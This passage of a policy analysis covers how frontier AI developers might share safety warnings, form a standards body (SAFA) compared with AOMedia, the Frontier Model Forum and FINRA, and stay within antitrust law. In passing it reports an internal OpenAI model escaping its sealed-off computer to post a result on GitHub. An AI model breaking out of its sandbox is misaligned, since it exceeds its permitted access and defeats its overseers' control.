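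Punishing a rule-breaker is also more awkward. AOMedia's penalty can be automatic because a lawsuit is public and has a date. A developer that trained a model on a rival's report would do it in private, so somebody would have to investigate before the penalty applied. Losing a licence mostly hurts the codec maker itself, but cutting an AI developer off from all warnings would put its users, and possibly everyone else, in more danger. Under the draft, a punished developer would therefore still receive urgent warnings.

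Like AOMedia's licence, the fourth term binds only the companies that sign it. A hospital whose records an AI agent had destroyed, for example, would never have agreed to give up its right to sue, and its lawyers could ask a court for the developer's reports. A report dated 1 March about a flaw that the developer still hadn't fixed when the damage occurred in April would be excellent evidence of negligence.

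The companies that received the report could face claims too. Dolby argues that Snap should pay more because its earlier licence shows it knew about the patents. A hospital could similarly argue that a developer had read a rival's warning, had the same flaw and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might then advise a company not to join, because it can't be blamed for ignoring a warning it never received.

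Legislation could solve this in a way that no contract between developers can. Congress already protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information. A similar law for AI could stop claimants from using the exchange of a warning as evidence, but still let them prove from other records that the company knew about the flaw and failed to fix it. If the law also shielded companies from liability for that failure, a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous flaw by describing it to its competitors.

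## Deciding who controls the body and who must join

A safety-sharing agreement needs someone to check that members look for their own flaws, and to act against those that don't. AOMedia didn't need that much power, because engineers can test a rival's decoder by playing a video on it, and a company that sues over AV1 loses its licences the same day. AI developers have more to decide, including who votes on the rules and what happens to a company that won't join. So far they have founded one body that can't enforce anything and planned another whose powers nobody has explained.

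### AOMedia's structure, and Google's place in it

AOMedia has two levels of membership. About a dozen governing members, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix, have seats on its board. Ordinary members can work on the technology but have no seat. Legally, AOMedia is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that provides a ready-made legal structure for groups writing standards, so the seven founders didn't have to set up their own company and negotiate its constitution. The foundation later became part of the Linux Foundation, which also hosts MCP, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

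Anyone can read and copy AOMedia's specification and reference software, so a company that falls out with the board can keep using AV1. The division of board seats therefore matters less than it would in a body that could give its members orders.

Google has more influence over AOMedia than its one seat suggests. It supplied AV1's starting code and the chair of the group that developed it, and it runs the servers that host the reference software. There seems to be no published breakdown of the work by company, but Google's staff appear in the public log of changes more than any other company's.

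Counting those changes would overstate Google's control, because others wrote some of the most widely used AV1 software. Intel and Netflix developed SVT-AV1, an encoder that AOMedia adopted in 2020 as the basis for its production software. VideoLAN, the non-profit behind the VLC media player, wrote the decoder dav1d with funding from AOMedia, and several major browsers use it. Google also can't change the finished AV1 format, because televisions already sold couldn't play video in the altered format.

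YouTube's audience gives Google power that no voting rule can remove. If YouTube offered its sharpest video only in AV2, television makers would have to support AV2 whatever they thought of AOMedia's board.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The announcement on Google's blog promised a charter, an executive board to lead the work and an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The forum's aims were modest, and its *Our purpose* calls it "one vehicle" for companies to discuss and act on safety.

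That October the four founders and some philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reports that the Meridian Institute (not Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri) would hand out the grants, with advice from outside experts, company representatives and grant specialists.

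The FMF publishes guidance and passes on warnings under its sharing agreement, but it can't make a member send a warning or delay a model. An April 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it, and that it lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Its weak powers probably help explain its wide membership, since a company gives up little by joining a body that can't punish it.

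### From Google's framework to SAFA

In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation of AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google wanted a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, and called its version a FARO. OpenAI preferred to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. OpenAI's blueprint, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would also have copied state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then overridden the states.

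Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued for the FINRA model in a personal essay on 14 July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Under his proposal, the leading AI companies would pay for the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). The body would develop capability tests to decide which models counted as frontier, and then check those models for dangers, working with government laboratories where national security was at stake. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

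Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the essay's idea, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. It also appealed to David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who had generally opposed anything resembling a licence but thought this better than direct regulation. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise the new body.

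The plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang held it up, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and both explanations could be true. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

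Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a head start. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already talking when, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information revealed the plan for SAFA. The founders hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

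SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, according to 李's summary. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. But the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, so they may choose them before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

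The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add more. The choice largely determines how big SAFA would have to be. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a hundred of them would cost as much as INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, spent in total in 2010. SAFA would also need a great deal of computing power.

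People being considered for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Two possible science advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. SAFA had not yet approached all of them. Both scientists know the subject well, but METR might need SAFA's accreditation, and Christiano helps run the foundation that controls OpenAI, a company SAFA would judge. Either would have to give up a role or stay out of some decisions.

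By early December, the three companies seem not to have announced a chief executive, a list of members or a launch date.

### What FINRA can do that SAFA could not

FINRA is a private non-profit, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. Its rules bind members with the force of law. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for new rules, and the SEC can rewrite them.

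Suppose a brokerage charges pensioners hidden commissions. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records, and FINRA's enforcement staff can fine it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If it refuses to cooperate, FINRA can expel it, and an expelled firm can't legally keep selling securities to the public.

SAFA would have no such hold over an AI developer. If its testers found that Gemini helped users make weapons, and Google disagreed, Google could release the model anyway or leave SAFA. Stan points out that nobody has said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Members could sign a contract agreeing to hold back any model that fails testing, and a court might enforce it, but the contract would bind only the companies that signed.

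Supervision also keeps a body like FINRA working after it has written its first rules. Thomas expects that an industry regulator, if it faces no pressure, will write one set of rules that meets its legal duties and then stop. The proposed solution is a government supervisor that can demand a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's version is inadequate. Without a supervisor, SAFA's founders would face this pressure only if Congress seemed likely to act. At least one of them, OpenAI, says it wants Congress to act. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, lists OpenAI's support for the federal FRONTIER Act among the signs that the industry is looking for ways to be held accountable.

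Even with its legal powers, FINRA may be too lenient. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. For example, a firm that would have to spend $20 million a year on compliance would save money by paying a $10 million fine every other year instead. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms that sue over securities, but none still seems suspiciously few.

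Federal supervision has its own drawback. Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the politics of the White House, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. CAISI's recent history supports this. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. SAFA would be safer from such interference. Thomas proposes putting a private board, whose members the president can't remove, between the supervisor and the companies.

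### Why the three labs wanted a regulator

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the unpredictable fee that the video companies disliked is an unpredictable delay. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas recounts that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so neither company had a written standard it could have met in advance.

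Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains why waiting is so expensive. A developer earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it, and every week of delay shortens that period. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $100 million a week until rivals catch up, 26 weeks after the planned release date. A three-week delay costs $300 million, because the rivals keep working and still catch up on the same date.

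In the payoff test, that loss counts as an outside penalty (F), which was zero for the hypothetical test harness. If passing SAFA's tests got a model released on time, F could be larger than the rest of the sum, and the three labs would have as strong a commercial motive as royalties gave AOMedia's founders.

But AOMedia's founders could avoid at least some of HEVC's fees by using their own codec, whereas AI developers who founded SAFA would still answer to the Commerce Department. They would gain only if officials accepted SAFA's tests in place of their own judgement, which the White House has not promised. Hyperdimensional doubts that the administration would stick for long even to a standard it had written.

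Frightening incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, added to the pressure. Kahn describes another case, in which an internal OpenAI model spent an hour finding a way out of its sealed-off computer so it could post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's use and built new safeguards. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, echoed the warning.

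September's alarm came too late to explain the plan, though, because according to Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, Hassabis's July essay had set off the talks. Similarly, AOMedia's founders had been talking for over a year when HEVC Advance published its price list. The export controls are a more plausible explanation, since they came before the essay, but Google published its own framework in the same month, and outsiders can't tell whether one prompted the other.

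Political pressure was also inconsistent. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, three months after his administration had forced a leading model off the market. A company can't plan its releases around such shifts, so it has good reason to want a fixed standard, whatever its executives believe about the danger.

### Who writes the rules, and who escapes them

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. According to 李, some people in the industry share the worry and think SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers. Chatbot subscribers have gone further by suing four companies, which they allege illegally agreed to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit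 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The cost of rules falls more heavily on small companies. Suppose SAFA's tests and audits cost each developer $30 million a year. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.3% of its revenue on them, and a company with $200 million would spend 15%. The founders could create this burden without intending to, because engineers at a large company tend to write down what their own company already does and already employs people to do.

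Thomas replies that these costs are tiny compared with the computing costs of training a frontier model. That is fair for a start-up spending $500 million on training, which could probably afford another $30 million. It doesn't help a smaller company that the rules cover by mistake, so the choice of threshold matters a lot. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and let the supervisor add companies that were plainly trying to avoid the threshold. The measure is rough, as Thomas admits, because it counts the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. A developer with more efficient methods could build a dangerous model and stay under the threshold.

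SAFA would write its own benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. Thomas warns that established companies have an interest in drawing this boundary to suit themselves, and therefore proposes that the government supervisor draw it, but SAFA has no such supervisor.

AOMedia's founders also wrote their rules before most of the industry had joined, but this caused less resentment among manufacturers. A company outside AOMedia could use AV1 for free, and Apple could join in 2018 and get a seat on the board. An AI developer outside SAFA might find that banks or government departments bought only from companies that met SAFA's standards. Thomas suggests that the government could make meeting those standards a condition of its own purchases. Thomas also expects early members to shape rules that last, and presents this as a reason to join early, while Gomez complains about the same prospect.

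The opposite worry is that outsiders will escape the rules. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be part of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Even then, Meta could ignore an announcement from SAFA that its next model needed testing.

Meta seems generally willing to work with rivals. It sits on AOMedia's board and belongs to the FMF, neither of which can delay its products. Joining a body that can hold up a release would mean giving up much more control, and a company that distrusts the founders has good reason to refuse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety laboratory LawZero, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

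A law could deal with many of the outsiders, but not all. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and other suppliers from offering a foreign model in the United States until it had passed the same tests as an American one. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote, as foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges already do. The supervisor could also test open-weight models at public expense and register those that passed. Businesses could use only registered models and would have to swear that they had not weakened the models' safeguards.

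Thomas concedes that these measures would reach a hospital or a bank more easily than a criminal with a downloaded copy of a model. Kahn adds that a foreign government building a model for its own army wouldn't care whether it could sell the model in America.

Some campaigners would rather not have an industry regulator. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government set binding standards and send its own examiners to check them. Private inspectors would help only once there were enough of them to resist pressure from the companies, and the government would still make the final decision. Thomas agrees that Congress could in theory give an agency the money and freedom to do this well. But Congress doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year, and it has repeatedly created industry regulators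 with the flexibility it denies to agencies.

That is a reasonable argument for a supervised body with compulsory membership and a government veto, but a much weaker one for SAFA, which for now would have the industry's money and expertise without the supervision.

### How to tell whether SAFA is independent

The table compares SAFA with the three existing bodies.

| Body | Who votes | Who pays | What a company loses by staying out |
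|---|---|---|---|
| AOMedia | Governing members | Its members | Influence over the design, though it can still use the codec |
| FMF | An executive board set up by the founding companies | Its members | Private warnings from rivals |
| FINRA | 12 public and 10 industry governors | The firms it regulates | The right to sell securities to the public |
| SAFA, as planned | Not announced | Not announced, though Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | Not announced |

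The first thing to check is whether people from outside the industry can outvote the founders. On FINRA's board, the ten industry governors need votes from two of the twelve public governors for a majority. How the outsiders are chosen matters as much as their number. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. This should produce governors companies respect, but it would also let five of ten industry governors block a candidate they thought too strict.

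FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member. If SAFA adopted this rule, it would have to decide whether a professor who takes no salary from Google but depends on free access to its models has such a relationship.

Auditors have already faced the same question. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of several developers' models. Its founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that audited companies "can pay but not select".

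Pooling helps only if the budget can survive any contributor leaving. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of SAFA's costs, a founder facing a bad report could threaten to withdraw its third. Thomas would instead charge a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Google is one of those companies, so it would still have some influence, and only a law could impose the levy on firms that hadn't agreed to it. A simpler safeguard would be for each founder to pay several years' contributions in advance.

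Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. SAFA would improve on this if it could publish a failed assessment, with the model's name and the reason, without the company's permission. INPO could keep its grades private because an insurer and a regulator could penalise bad plants, but SAFA would have no insurer or regulator to penalise labs.

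Outsiders should also watch for the first decision against a founder. SAFA's charter should bar a company from voting on its own case, but no one can tell from a charter whether the staff feel free to use their powers. Thomas expects rivals to favour strict enforcement, because each would like to see the others under scrutiny. They might equally be lenient with one another, since each knows its own model will be judged next.

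If SAFA passed 30 of the founders' models in its first two years and failed none, the models might be safe or the tests might be too easy. Comparing its results with those of METR and the government institutes would help show which. It would be a bad sign if others found five serious problems that SAFA had missed, or if SAFA passed a long run of models without delaying any release by even a week.

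Any such decision will have little effect if a founder can avoid it by resigning immediately. The companies could prevent this by agreeing that a member stays bound for a year after giving notice, which is longer than most frontier models stay ahead of their rivals.

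## Keeping the cooperation within competition law

The more firmly SAFA bound its members, the more its rules would resemble an agreement among competitors to restrict what they sell, which competition law exists to stop. The European Commission opened a competition inquiry into AOMedia's patent licence. Four customers of the AI developers filed a competition suit six days after the developers' leaders publicly discussed slowing down together.

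### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". If courts read that literally, it would outlaw almost every contract, since a bakery that promises its bread to one café can't sell the same loaves to another. Courts therefore interpret it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

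A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each, the agreement is illegal even if the bakers made it because they needed rest. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If the same bakeries shared a delivery van, a customer who sued would have to show that the arrangement raised prices or made the bread worse, and the bakeries could answer that it cut their costs.

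Courts may not count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that judges might be more generous to AI developers, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the developers' products. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to test that argument.

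Plaintiffs who win can recover three times what they lost. Suppose an illegal delay reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for three months. The subscribers would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million, all of it from any one of the companies involved.

European law similarly distinguishes agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that only have that effect. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or technology and that consumers get a fair share of the gain.

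### American protections for joint work

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint work its broadest protection. Congress passed the first version, for research, in 1984, and added production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004. The act, which has no expiry date, guarantees that courts will judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing also escape triple damages.

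The act would clearly cover two developers building a test harness together, but not an agreement between them on when to release their models, because it excludes agreements that restrict the partners' marketing beyond what the joint work requires. A standards body qualifies only if it has open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Even then, the act protects the body but not the companies taking part. SAFA would probably not qualify if its three founders wrote the rules by themselves.

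Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue them. The department replies in a business review letter. In 1997, for example, it said it did not intend to challenge the MPEG-2 patent pool. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. But neither a letter nor an opinion stops a customer or a state from suing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, because it exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange details of cyber threats for security purposes. They still can't exchange prices, customer lists or plans for competing. A description of how hackers tried to steal a model would qualify, but a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus might not, because the act is about protecting computer systems and the data on them. Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it with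 short extensions. One of these ran to 30 September 2026, so a company relying on the act after that date would have to check that Congress had renewed it. Even without the act, companies are unlikely to get into trouble for sharing details of cyber threats. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that they did not see properly designed exchanges of this kind as an antitrust problem.

Companies also used to have general guidelines on working with competitors. The two agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to protect AI safety and security work explicitly. In a comment for the Mercatus Center, a former FTC general counsel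 listed standards and safety testing among the kinds of AI collaboration that often help competition.

The missing guidelines seem to have affected at least one exchange of warnings. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the companies sharing evidence of model copying through the FMF were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another. That is surprising, because such warnings are among the least risky things rivals can share. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of scrutiny can deter even plainly beneficial collaboration. In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead suggested that Congress could extend the existing protections to safety work or copy the exemption for cyber threats.

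### The European inquiry into AOMedia

In July 2022 Reuters reported that the European Commission had been sending companies a questionnaire about AOMedia. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *EU Antitrust Regulators Probing Tech Group AOM's Video Licensing Policy*, the Commission had information that AOMedia and its members might be imposing "mandatory royalty-free cross licensing" on innovators outside the alliance. The Commission also asked about the clause that ends a company's licences if it sues over AV1.

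A competition authority can object even to a free codec, because buyers can break competition law too, as when supermarkets agree on the most they will pay farmers for milk. AOMedia's members included many of the largest users of video patents. If they could jointly push the price of other people's inventions to zero, research companies might have no income to pay for the next invention, and viewers who saved money at first might get worse codecs later. MLex's *Tech giants' Alliance for Open Media triggers EU antitrust questions* describes the allegation as one of stifling the emergence of rival video technology.

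The Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, or $30 billion for a company with $300 billion in sales. It closed its inquiry into AOMedia on 23 May 2023 for "priority reasons", and a spokesperson said the closure was not a finding of compliance or non-compliance (Foo, 2023, *EU antitrust regulators drop probe into tech group's video licensing policy*). So AI developers can't cite AOMedia as an arrangement the Commission approved. The case shows only that a consortium of very large companies can be investigated over its licence terms even when its product is free, and that the inquiry can end without the consortium changing its policy.

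### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

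OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Two days later Sam Altman wrote that the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane cited the airlines as a precedent, and they are a good one for sharing safety data, but they don't use that data to agree on how many flights to run.

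Both companies could be right, because joint work on tests and standards probably needs no waiver and a joint slowdown probably does. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

A waiver from officials would also give the companies only partial protection, since a federal agency can promise not to sue but can't stop customers or states from suing. Congress could protect the companies from those suits too. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It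 doesn't appear to have become law by early December, and it would have covered sharing information but not an agreement to slow down.

The president already has a similar power under the Defense Production Act. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government for national defence can use that approval as a defence against antitrust claims. But the Trump administration has called the AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that they want to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

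In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' replies on whether an agreement to slow AI needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and they disagreed mainly about how much guidance companies need. One thought a business review letter would suit the problem well. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may forbid it and because agencies might then start weighing other social goals too.

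### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that slower improvement makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' approving replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This gives careful executives a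 reason not to ask, at least in public, whether a plan is lawful.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the safety worries are fake. The Associated Press reports that they object only to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing to slow down together.

The case has weaknesses. Four executives who praise the same idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and American courts dismiss complaints that don't allege facts making an agreement plausible. Lehane confirmed weeks of joint work on safety, but that isn't the same as a promise to release models later. The subscribers would also have to prove that the models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. There seems to have been no public report of a ruling by early December.

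### Five agreements in order of legal risk

The table starts with the safest agreement. Its last column shows how much freedom each one leaves a careless developer.

| Agreement | How an American court would probably treat it | Legal risk | What a careless member could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test harness | Rule of reason | Very low | Skip the tests |
| Sharing attack details | Rule of reason, or exempt if it concerns a cyber threat | Low | Ignore the warning |
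| Adopting common test thresholds | Rule of reason if companies can ignore them | Moderate | Release the model anyway |
| Refusing to deal with labs that fail | Possibly illegal outright | High | Release only with help from other suppliers |
| Delaying releases together | Probably illegal outright | Very high | Release only by breaking the agreement |

A developer that publishes a harness for anyone to use, as Anthropic did with Petri, hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. If several developers build one together, they save money and none of them sells less as a result. They would run into trouble under competition law only if they used their meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

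Companies need to take a little more care when sharing attack details, because a warning about a new model's abilities may reveal when the model is due, but they can leave out the timing. They should also decide separately what to do about a suspicious customer. If OpenAI tells Google that an account appears to be copying its models, Google can close the account on its own judgement. But if the companies agree in advance to ban any customer that one of them bans, an innocent customer could sue them for organising a boycott.

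Common thresholds are ordinary standards as long as they are voluntary. The developers could recommend that a model that gets a fifth of a virus test right should have stronger safeguards before release. If they promised not to release any model above the threshold, a court might treat the standard as an agreement to limit output. Another danger is that large companies will write a threshold to suit themselves. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. An AI standards body would be safer if small developers and independent experts could vote, and if it published its reasons.

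Refusing to deal with a lab that fails SAFA's tests would closely resemble an alleged boycott that the Supreme Court considered in 1961. In the 1950s the American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal to those it approved. A manufacturer whose burner failed complained that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The court let the manufacturer's case proceed, treating such a boycott as illegal outright. In 1985 it became more lenient towards groups that don't control something their competitors need, but that would hardly help Google, Microsoft and Amazon if they agreed not to rent computing power to a developer that had failed the tests. They could reduce the risk by letting SAFA publish the result and deciding separately whom to supply.

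Delaying releases together comes last because it directly limits what customers can buy. The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. A formal pact among the companies could be illegal outright.

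### Why the riskiest agreements may be the most useful

The agreements that most restrict careless developers are also the most likely to break competition law. Suppose six developers are about to release models with a new ability, and each released model has a 1% chance a month of causing a disaster until better safeguards are ready in three months. If all six release at once, the chance of a disaster before then is about 17%. Testing with a shared harness might reveal the problem and lead four developers to wait, which would reduce the chance to about 6%. An agreement that made all six wait would reduce it to zero.

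A joint delay could be less effective than that. If a seventh developer outside the agreement released a similar model, the chance would be about 3%, and the outsider would have gained three months on its more careful rivals. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The members could respond by refusing to supply the outsider, but that would add a boycott to their agreement to limit output.

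Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause hold also prove that the companies had an agreement and show its terms. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but its members could more easily ignore it.

The legal exposure would also outweigh most of the other costs in the payoff test. A one-in-four chance of having to pay the subscribers' hypothetical $360 million would add $90 million to L, which was $1 million for the shared harness. A company that captures only a small part of the benefit from preventing a disaster could justify that added cost only if the disaster were very large.

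AOMedia's founders hardly faced this conflict, because their agreement added a product to the market. H.264, HEVC and VP9 remained available, and members could keep using them, as Apple did with HEVC. Wider adoption of AV1 gave viewers and manufacturers more choice. The position would have been very different if the founders had agreed to stop supporting HEVC, or to hold back new phones until AV1 was ready.

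A law that required every developer to stop at a certain danger level would remove most of the conflict, since obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. Supervision can also help, as it did in 1975, when the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply to stock exchanges' fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. SAFA has no such supervisor, so its founders couldn't make the same argument. But they can lobby together for a law that would bind them all. American antitrust law protects joint requests to the government, and even the subscribers suing the founders don't object to such lobbying.
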